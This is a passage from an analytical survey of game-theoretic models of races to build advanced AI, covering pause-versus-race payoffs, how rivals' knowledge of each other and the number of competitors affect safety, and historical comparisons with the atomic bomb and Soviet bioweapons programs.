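The last range does not appear in the simpler derivation, where a side that waits can do nothing about the danger. Here a state that pauses might still finish first, and if it does, its AI is safe. The boundaries between the ranges also depend on how reliably extra capability brings victory. If a state that races alone wins only 68% of the time, the boundaries are at about 0.8 and 2.2, and racing is less tempting because it adds less to the chance of winning.

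Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. By the same formulas, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing against a pausing leader until *C* passes 3.6, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "subversion". A large American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

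All this assumes that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe. If some danger remained after the pause, pausing would be worth less and *C* would have to be higher. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating risks that threaten both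 countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

### What goes into the danger

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* describes three dangers of a race to superintelligence, of which loss of control is only one. They start from two beliefs that advocates of racing already hold, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that these beliefs make a race extremely dangerous.

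The first danger is war, because a rival may attack the project to stop it. A rival that didn't understand the stakes might hold off, but it wouldn't be racing either, so there would be no need to race against it. A rival might also fail to notice the project, but the data centers and their power supply would be hard to hide. Or it might hold off because it expects to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to be careful. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because it either lets the rival keep up or fails and gives the rival more reason to attack.

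The second danger, loss of control, is also worse if the military advantage is decisive. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Such an advantage would probably require a very rapid jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that the few people who control a superintelligence could use it to overthrow their own government.

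A state has to avoid all three dangers. If each had a 10% chance of ruining the project's value, the total would be 27%, well above the 10% threshold. But not everyone would count all three as losses. The people who would hold the concentrated power might welcome it, as might an authoritarian government. War is more widely feared, although a paper by Sarah Kreps in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses how faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Both governments have the most reason to avoid loss of control.

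The argument works only against people who believe in a decisive advantage, and some doubt that the prize is that large. *Against racing to AGI* argues that advocates of racing overestimate its private benefits and underestimate its risks. A smaller *W* lowers the line and makes restraint easier. But *W* and *D* probably rise and fall together, since an AI too weak to defeat an army is also less likely to destroy humanity. Someone who doubts the prize should therefore be careful about assuming the worst possible disaster.

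### The case that no treaty can hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case against relying on a treaty in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also understand what they could gain from it. If falling a few months behind might mean never catching up, each would be tempted to break the treaty with a crash program and would fear that the others were about to do the same.

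Aschenbrenner compares a ban on superintelligence with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A side that secretly built another hundred would have gained very little. If both had disarmed completely, the same hundred might have been decisive. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble complete disarmament, because everyone would start from zero and the technology would be changing fast.

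Ash adds that countries can own nuclear weapons without using them, so a country that is attacked can retaliate. But building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. If a rival built one in secret and kept control of it, there would be no time to build another in response.

These arguments explain why a side would fear a breakout, but they omit part of the risk to the side that breaks out. That side wins *W* only if it keeps control of its AI. With *p* at 20% and *D* at 9*W*, a successful secret project has an expected payoff of −*W*, while keeping the treaty has a payoff of 0. The AI's danger to its builder is therefore enough to deter the project without retaliation. A crash program would mean rushing to superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner himself describes as extremely risky.

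The fear of a breakout is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner expects a Chinese victory to be catastrophic and possibly permanent, and the worse defeat would be, the more trust a government needs before it holds back. If a lead of a few months is decisive, inspectors would have to discover a secret project within weeks. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They admit that detection could become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. The distinction between civilian AI and a superintelligence project already looks less clear than it did in December 2024, since the companies closest to AGI also sell their models to the public and use them to speed up their own research.

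The American defense think tank NIPP (2026) expects China to sign a treaty intending to cheat. It argues that American companies would obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. This is a good reason not to accept promises without inspections, but it doesn't show that China would gain from cheating. Whether it would depends on how dangerous Beijing thinks superintelligence is.

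Aschenbrenner's alternative is for democracies to build a lead of about two years. They could then use some of it for safety, perhaps by slowing down for six months at a critical point, and offer China a deal once it was clear that China would lose. He thinks a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. China is currently about three months behind, which is much closer to the two-month case than to the two-year lead he wants.

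### Disagreement about the risk

The derivation gives both sides the same *p*. Suppose instead that one side puts it at 2% and the other at 20%, again with *W* = 10 and *D* = 90. The confident side expects 8 from building alone, so it builds whatever its rival does. If the wary side knows this, it builds too, because it expects −18 from building and −26 from waiting. The confident side would prefer a mutual pause (0) to a race (−1.8), so it might well sign a treaty. But it would break the treaty if it thought no one would notice, much as NIPP expects of China.

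It isn't obvious which government is the confident one. The post by ikaxas mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control", though an outsider can't easily tell how much that means. Müller quotes a memo in which the US Department of War accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Either government could also misstate its estimate, since one that planned to break out would benefit from sounding frightened.

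Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters by researchers, polls, and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and it is stronger evidence about researchers and the public than about the few people in Washington and Beijing who would decide.

Better science could settle such a disagreement, as it did before the first atomic test, when physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. The physicists calculated that the chance was very small and went ahead. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and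 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. If *D* is 9*W*, the experts are divided over whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

*p* also probably differs between builders. In a 2023 TIME essay, Katja Grace described the worry that if a safer lab pauses, the future may belong to a more reckless one. Suppose each side puts the risk from its own AI at 5% and from its rival's at 30%. Each will then build regardless of what the other does, because 5% is below the 10% line. They can't both be right about who is more careful, but these beliefs still put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

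The risk may also depend on whether anyone else is building. A side with no competitor can take its time, which is why Aschenbrenner wants a long lead. Suppose *p* is 5% for a lone builder and 20% for each side in a race. Building alone is then worth 5, racing is worth −18 to each side, and letting the rival build alone is worth −14. This is a game of chicken, in which each side would most like to build alone but would rather give way than race. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but their model assumes that the danger does not increase when a second country accelerates, and they list this among the assumptions that future work might change.

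In chicken, a player can win by convincing the other that it will not stop. Aschenbrenner's plan to get far ahead and then offer terms resembles this strategy. If both sides try it, they end up in the race both wanted to avoid. The trailing side could also attack instead of giving way, and Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" initially.

The last assumption to test is that only the winner's mistakes matter. Suppose instead that both projects continue and that losing control of either AI would ruin everyone. At *p* = 20%, the chance of disaster when both build is then 36%. If its rival builds, each side expects −32.4 from joining the race and −26 from staying out, so it stays out. With these payoffs, waiting is better whatever the rival does once *p* is above about 11%. Whether a second project adds to the danger therefore matters almost as much as the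 size of *p*. A second project adds no danger if the first superintelligence can stop all later ones, and that power is also what would make finishing first so valuable.

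## How racing lowers safety, and what rivals' knowledge of each other changes

A developer building advanced AI has to choose how careful to be, and being careful takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this choice that several later researchers have built on. In the model, teams can end up taking large risks even when they would all be better off being careful. Surprisingly, they can take larger risks when they know more about each other.

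### The founding model

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because no other team finishes its AI.

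A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government thought Chinese domination was no better than extinction, so its enmity is 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. At μ = 10, doing so would close only a tenth of the gap between them.

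Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All *n* teams then face the same choice, so in the symmetric Nash equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so a win instead of a loss is worth *es*. The expected benefit is ε*es*/μ.
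- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

The team stops cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which happens at

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 20%, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose total safety and the danger disappears.

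If two fully hostile teams both start at total safety, each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 90%, it wins about 60% of the time and expects 0.54, so both have a reason to cut. They stop at 50%, where each expects only 0.25, because a team that moved alone to 40% or back up to 60% would expect about 0.24. Both end up worse off than if they had kept total safety, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

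Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favor approaches in which skimping on safety gives a team little advantage. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also favor having fewer teams, although in their model extra teams don't always raise the risk.

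### Why it can be worse to know more

Armstrong and colleagues considered teams that don't know their own capability because they had in mind the AI research of 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today's labs know much more, since they can at least compare their models on public tests.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses

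$$s=\frac{c}{1+e(n-1)}$$

again capped at 1. Two fully hostile teams each choose a safety level of half their capability. At μ = 1, even the strongest possible team therefore chooses only 50%, the level it would have chosen in ignorance, and every other team chooses less. A weak team seldom wins, and its precautions matter only if it does, so it gives up little by dropping them. Stronger teams cut their own safety to stay ahead of the gamblers.

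The stronger team still always wins. With two teams, the winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team has to choose a safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore prevent a challenge by keeping its safety no higher than Δ/*e*.

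At full enmity, a leader with a capability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.6 can afford a safety level of 30%. If the rival is at 0.8, it can afford only 10%. The lead averages 1/3 when μ = 1, so the chance of disaster is again 2/3. That the two answers match is a coincidence of these particular values, as the formulas for two teams make clear:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
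|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. When capability matters a lot (μ = 2 or 4), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. A team with only private knowledge takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. With public knowledge, two strong teams will also take big risks if they are close, which is more likely than both being weak. In the last row, where enmity is lower, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge, because a team that knows it is behind has less reason to challenge, so the leader can be more careful.

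Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might share more information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keep more secret otherwise. But they admit that secrecy may destroy the trust needed for an agreement. Secrecy would also be hard for AI companies, which publish their test scores to attract customers.

### Adding luck

In the founding model the highest score always wins, but research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore give the lower score a chance. If one of two states leads by *k* in score, it wins with probability

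$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-mk)}$$

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. (This formula depends on the difference between two scores, not their ratio, so its values of *m* can't be compared with the earlier values of *d*.) For two fully hostile states and μ = 1, their assumptions lead to these results:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | Disaster risk if both know they are equal |
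|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 31% | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 42% | 80% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Luck makes states more careful because cutting corners then gives them little advantage. The effect is largest when two states know they are evenly matched. Without luck, each would drop all its precautions for a tiny lead, but at *m* = 5 such a lead is hardly worth anything, and they settle at a safety level of 40%.

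This partly reverses the earlier conclusion about information. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful, while rivals who can't see each other still worry about being behind. Luck also lets weak and reckless states win more often. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness.

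For AI, the value of openness depends on how decisive the race is. If several companies can go on selling similar models, letting them see where they stand probably helps. If a small lead in self-improving AI would decide the race, published scores showing the leaders a few points apart could make them more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive near the end, when researchers understand what remains to be done. Openness that had helped until then could become dangerous, and the rivals would still know what they had learned about each other.

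In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also affect safety, perhaps because both sides run dangerous tests during the race. The winner's choice counts for a fraction γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. If two fully hostile states don't know their capabilities and luck plays no part, each chooses a safety level of γ/2 at μ = 1. The chance of disaster is then 50% when only the winner's choice counts and 75% when both states' choices count equally. In the second case, a state's caution still slows it just as much, but half of overall safety depends on its rival.

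Here both states have already entered the race, and they choose only how careful to be. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier one, in which a dangerous second project can lead a state to stay out.

### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds time to the analysis. Two states gradually learn about a technology, passing through three levels of knowledge. Once a state reaches the third level, the technology is completely safe for it to use. Before then, each state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at the second level, use a weaker version that it understands better. The state that is behind may catch up or run out of time.

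A simplified example shows when such a laggard will gamble. Suppose that it will certainly lose if it waits, which is worth −*e*, and that a disaster is worth −1. If it rushes, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability δ, and otherwise loses. Rushing is then better if

$$e>\frac{\delta}{w+\delta}$$

With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if enmity is above 0.4. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5%, and the chance of disaster is the same, it gambles only if enmity is above 0.8.

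The most dangerous laggard is hostile and fairly capable. A state far behind has little reason to try to catch up, and one that does catch up may become more careful, because it can achieve the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high, a level race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In the founding model, by contrast, two teams that know they are level drop all their precautions. Those teams have to act at once, whereas states in the later model can wait for better knowledge and still hope to win.

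A large lead doesn't guarantee safety, even if the leader uses it responsibly. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar problem, "subversion", in which the state behind races while the leader pauses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental support. Its participants were drawn to unsafe choices as a way to recover from a disadvantage.

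Stafford and colleagues also find that, in their model, making the most powerful version of the technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In an example with fairly low enmity (0.3), one state starts ahead. If each use of its most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use only the weaker version if the other catches up. Below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. Under the model's rules, cutting the risk per use from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

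Making a technology safer can encourage people to use it more, which researchers call risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had so far declined to field for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough, even though the remaining danger was still large. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies because they are more likely to be using their most powerful technology already, in which case making it safer reduces the danger.

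The safety improvement in the example does harm because it is just large enough to change the states' behavior but too small to make up for that change. This doesn't mean that safety research is harmful in general. But a lab that reports a safety advance should consider what the advance will lead others to deploy, as well as how much safer it makes the model they already use.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

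A leader might be able to pay a laggard not to race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, argue that in some cases the leader should offer knowledge instead of money. In their model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, one of which will eventually lead to a transformative AI. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

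Paying the laggard to stop its research may fail because the gap keeps growing while it does none. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal, or start racing before it loses its chance. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the gap stays constant, so the laggard remains a threat and the leader has a reason to keep its word. Sharing also means only one side runs dangerous experiments.

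Sometimes the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one high-stakes example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard thinks its chance of winning is too good to give up. With a lead of three or more, the leader is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself. If the benefits of ordinary AI are very large, no gap allows a deal, because each side wants those discoveries for itself as soon as possible.

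Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb, including several that American intelligence had thought could build one within a decade, objected that they were getting nothing in return. The final treaty promised them civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build a bomb but only nine have, though alliances and security guarantees also helped limit the spread.

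The history does not fit the model perfectly. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one scholar rejects the idea of a bargain, and that some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons. The problem could be worse with AI, since the knowledge behind an ordinary commercial model is much of what a lab would need to build a more powerful one. The laggard also has to accept that its rival will get transformative AI first, which is easier if it expects a share of the benefits than if it expects to be dominated.

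### The atomic bomb

The race for the atomic bomb is a historical test of whether racing lowers safety, since the builders feared both their rival and the technology. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that he privately urged the government to delay and remained worried until the first bomb was tested in 1945. They take the decision to go ahead as evidence that competition outweighed safety.

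Ord (2022), drawing on Richard Rhodes's history, gives a different account in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. In this account, the scientists did not ignore the danger. The team did its calculations immediately, and the results convinced even Teller.

Ord is nevertheless uneasy about how they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. In 1954, American scientists doing a somewhat similar calculation wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion, which was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

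In the models, a team knows exactly how safe it is, but the 1942 team had to estimate its safety, and the conditions of the race made that estimate less reliable. A developer can therefore take a larger risk than it intended, even if it tries to be careful.

What the Americans knew about the German bomb project fits the theory well at first and badly later. At first, they behaved like a team that can't see its rival and fears it is behind. In June 1942, Arthur Compton warned that German bombs might fall on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. The warning also served Compton's own goal of speeding up the American project.

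At about the same time, the Germans were deciding not to make a serious attempt. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, by the end of 1942 they thought a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Wellerstein adds that they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would manage it either. So the Germans dropped out because they doubted that anyone would build a bomb, whereas a laggard in the models drops out because it knows it is losing.

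The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not accept this as final while other explanations remained possible. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was speaking of the race with Germany in the past tense. In November, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German sites concluded that there was no German bomb.

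In the founding model, a leader that discovers it is far ahead can use its lead for safety. When the Americans learned they were far ahead of Germany, they kept building the bomb, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos. Wellerstein describes how the project's purpose had shifted from deterring Germany to using the bomb against Japan, which had none. The bomb was valuable whether or not anyone else was close to building one, and the Americans wanted it before the war ended. The founding model leaves out this reason for haste, because its teams want to finish before their rivals but otherwise lose nothing by finishing later.

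In a popular quotation, Albert Einstein says he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Ord traces the remark to *Newsweek* in March 1947, not to a letter to President Roosevelt, as Emery-Xu and colleagues say. Roosevelt had died almost two years earlier. The remark shows that a false belief about a rival drew at least one influential person into the race. Ord thinks that racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew, although signs of American work slightly sped up the German project.

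The evidence on decisiveness is harder to interpret. Early estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As that uncertainty shrank, the Americans began to keep their results secret and spent much more on the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a race becoming more decisive. But the world was also going to war, which would explain the secrecy and spending just as well. And the physicist Leo Szilard had been keeping the idea of a chain reaction secret since 1933, long before anyone knew whether a bomb would work.

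The missile race of the 1950s has been cited as another case of private information. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only four missiles, compared with its own 40. Yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Some of that growth may have come from decisions made before 1961, but better information didn't end the build-up.

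### The Soviet bioweapons program

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Soviet biological weapons program as an example of both secrecy and danger. Much of the work took place in closed cities that most maps left out. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists put performance before safety partly because they feared the Americans might catch up. The United States had given up its own offensive program in 1969. If the biologists believed it was continuing in secret, they were racing a rival that had already stopped, much as the Americans had been in 1944.

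The program's best-known accident was an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Later investigators counted at least 66 deaths. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the deaths at more than 100 and misdate the leak to April 1982.

The Sverdlovsk accident shows that a weapons program can kill people who have nothing to do with it, but it is weak evidence that racing lowers safety, because laboratories also have accidents when there is no race. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite a study of high-security American laboratories that found about one accidental infection per 100 person-years of work. Blaming competition for Sverdlovsk would require showing that the Soviets skipped a precaution to save time and that a program under less pressure would have taken it.

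The harm also fell mainly on the country that caused it, whereas most of these models assume that a disaster hurts all competitors. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold when only the state responsible suffers. In that case, though, a state no longer has a reason to rush to prevent a reckless rival from causing a disaster first.

### What the models leave out

All of these models of racing assume that safety and performance conflict. They often do, as when a lab delays a release for safety testing. But an AI system that reliably does what its user wants is also a better product, so some safety work helps a company compete. The racing models apply best to precautions that customers can't see or won't pay for.

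In the founding model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, everyone also chooses only once, so nobody can see a rival slow down and respond in kind, or punish one that breaks a promise. Knowing that a rival is close can make a team reckless, but information may have the opposite effect when teams can respond to each other, because not knowing whether a rival is keeping its word can make restraint impossible. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, and in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), less timely information about rivals pushes the technology further into danger.

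Companies also have some choice over what their rivals learn. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed competitors how good the model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a case in which a lab proves only that a danger exists, and its rival has to guess how advanced the lab must be to have found it.

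In Ding's model, a warning makes acceleration look more dangerous to the rival, but it may also suggest that the rival is falling behind. If the second effect is strong enough, the rival sometimes speeds up. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Their silence makes a warning weaker evidence of progress, so the rival doesn't always respond.

Suppose a government pays labs to issue warnings, doubling what a lab gains from each one. In the range where the rival only sometimes responds, the number of warnings doubles and so does the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. An official who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of labs as before, and might think the policy was a complete success.

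Ding shows that without such payments, voluntary warnings reduce the total risk if a lab's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too. This holds even after counting the rival's acceleration, because a lab that expected its warning to make an accident more likely would keep quiet.

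## The number of competitors and the value of winning

Adding teams had a mixed effect in the founding model, and the results of later models differ sharply. In one, each additional firm makes the race more dangerous, while in another the race is most dangerous with two competitors and safer with ten. The economist Mattias Polborn worked on both models, so the difference must come from their assumptions.

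### More firms, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model an industry with a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same pool, more of it goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

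An invented race with the same trade-off shows how this can happen. All firms have equal budgets. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its budget it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 100, a disaster costs every firm 100, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0. The Nash equilibrium depends on the number of firms as follows.

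| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed (also the risk of disaster) | What each firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

A firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm wins. If the firms are evenly matched, each one's chance of winning falls from one in two when there are two firms to one in ten when there are ten. Each firm then has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never finish.

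With four or more firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0 to it, but none of them leaves the race. A firm that quit a race of four would expect a payoff of −25, because it could no longer win and the other three would still run a 25% risk of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms likewise race even though they would all prefer that nobody did. Because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", co-author Wioletta Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Each firm therefore has a selfish reason to want rules that bind them all.

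Whether extra resources make AGI safer depends on the same critical size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because each can work on safety as well as capabilities. Above the critical size, it raises the risk. A cap on computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but in a concentrated industry it might also make AGI more dangerous. Whether today's industry is above or below the critical size is hard to tell, because that depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be.

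### Two competitors as the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest with decisiveness *d* in which each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful, which helps the competitor win. But beyond some level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone.

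The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any competitor chooses. A competitor that is stricter than a rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions. In any equilibrium where competitors don't randomize, they all choose the same level of restriction.

That level depends only on the competitor that is most eager to win. Let *v* be the value of winning relative to the harm from a disaster, so that at *v* = 0.1 a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good. Suppose *d* is 3 and the risk is proportional to looseness. If one of two competitors has a *v* of 0.01 and the other has a *v* of 0.1, the risk is 6.7%, compared with 0.7% if both are at 0.01. Persuading the more careful competitor to care even more about safety would not reduce the risk.

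For *N* competitors, a level of looseness can be an equilibrium only if

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\times\frac{d\,v}{1+v/N}\le\varepsilon$$

where *v* belongs to the keenest competitor. On the right, ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions become 1% looser. If that chance falls from 60% to 58.8%, ε is 2. The left side measures the temptation to loosen restrictions a little further.

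The factor (*N* − 1)/*N*² is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. It falls because a little extra power is less likely to beat several rivals than one. The cost of a catastrophe to each competitor barely changes, since dying is no better in company. With *v* = 0.1 and risk proportional to looseness, the lowest risk that can be an equilibrium is:

| Competitors | (*N* − 1)/*N*² | Risk if *d* = 3 | Risk if *d* = 30 |
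|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 5.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.4% | 34% |

A lone developer would take no risk at all in this model, because power is useful only for beating others.

The benefit of extra competitors is smaller than Polborn's condition suggests, because the condition covers only small changes in restrictions. Among ten evenly matched competitors with *d* = 30, one that loosens its restrictions by 10% raises its chance of winning from 10% to 66%. The condition alone would allow an equilibrium with a risk of 21%, but competitors would abandon it, because larger changes like this one remain worthwhile until the risk reaches about 34%. So extra competitors help least when the contest is decisive and the danger is greatest.

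Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because nobody gains by being the only careful one, but Polborn thinks competitors would probably settle on the best equilibrium available. Two is the worst number of competitors only if the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a disaster. If the benefit is larger, three competitors are worse than two. Polborn considers a larger benefit unlikely, since almost nobody would accept a coin toss between winning and catastrophe.

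### Whose carelessness counts

In both examples, the incentive to cut corners shrinks with the number of competitors, *N*, in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², but the expected harm from doing so changes differently. In the invented race, a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins, so the expected harm falls as 1/*N*. The ratio of incentive to harm is therefore proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*, which rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.75 with four. In Polborn's model, a competitor that goes further than the rest endangers everyone whether or not it wins, so extra rivals reduce the incentive but leave most of the harm.

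The first assumption suits a race in which the first superintelligence stops all later ones, and the second suits a market in which several labs run similar models side by side. But Polborn also assumes that one threshold applies to everybody, so ten labs at the same level are no more dangerous than one. That assumption fit the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because the physics was the same for every country. It fits AI less well, because accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in also depend on how each company trains and tests its models.

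If accidents at different labs were independent, two labs with a 6.7% risk each would have a combined risk of 13%, and ten labs with 3.4% each would have a combined risk of 29%. These aren't equilibrium figures, because labs would probably choose different levels of risk if accidents were independent, but they show how easily Polborn's result could reverse. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), total risk also rises in the calibrated cases when each new lab adds a fixed hazard, even though individual labs may slow down.

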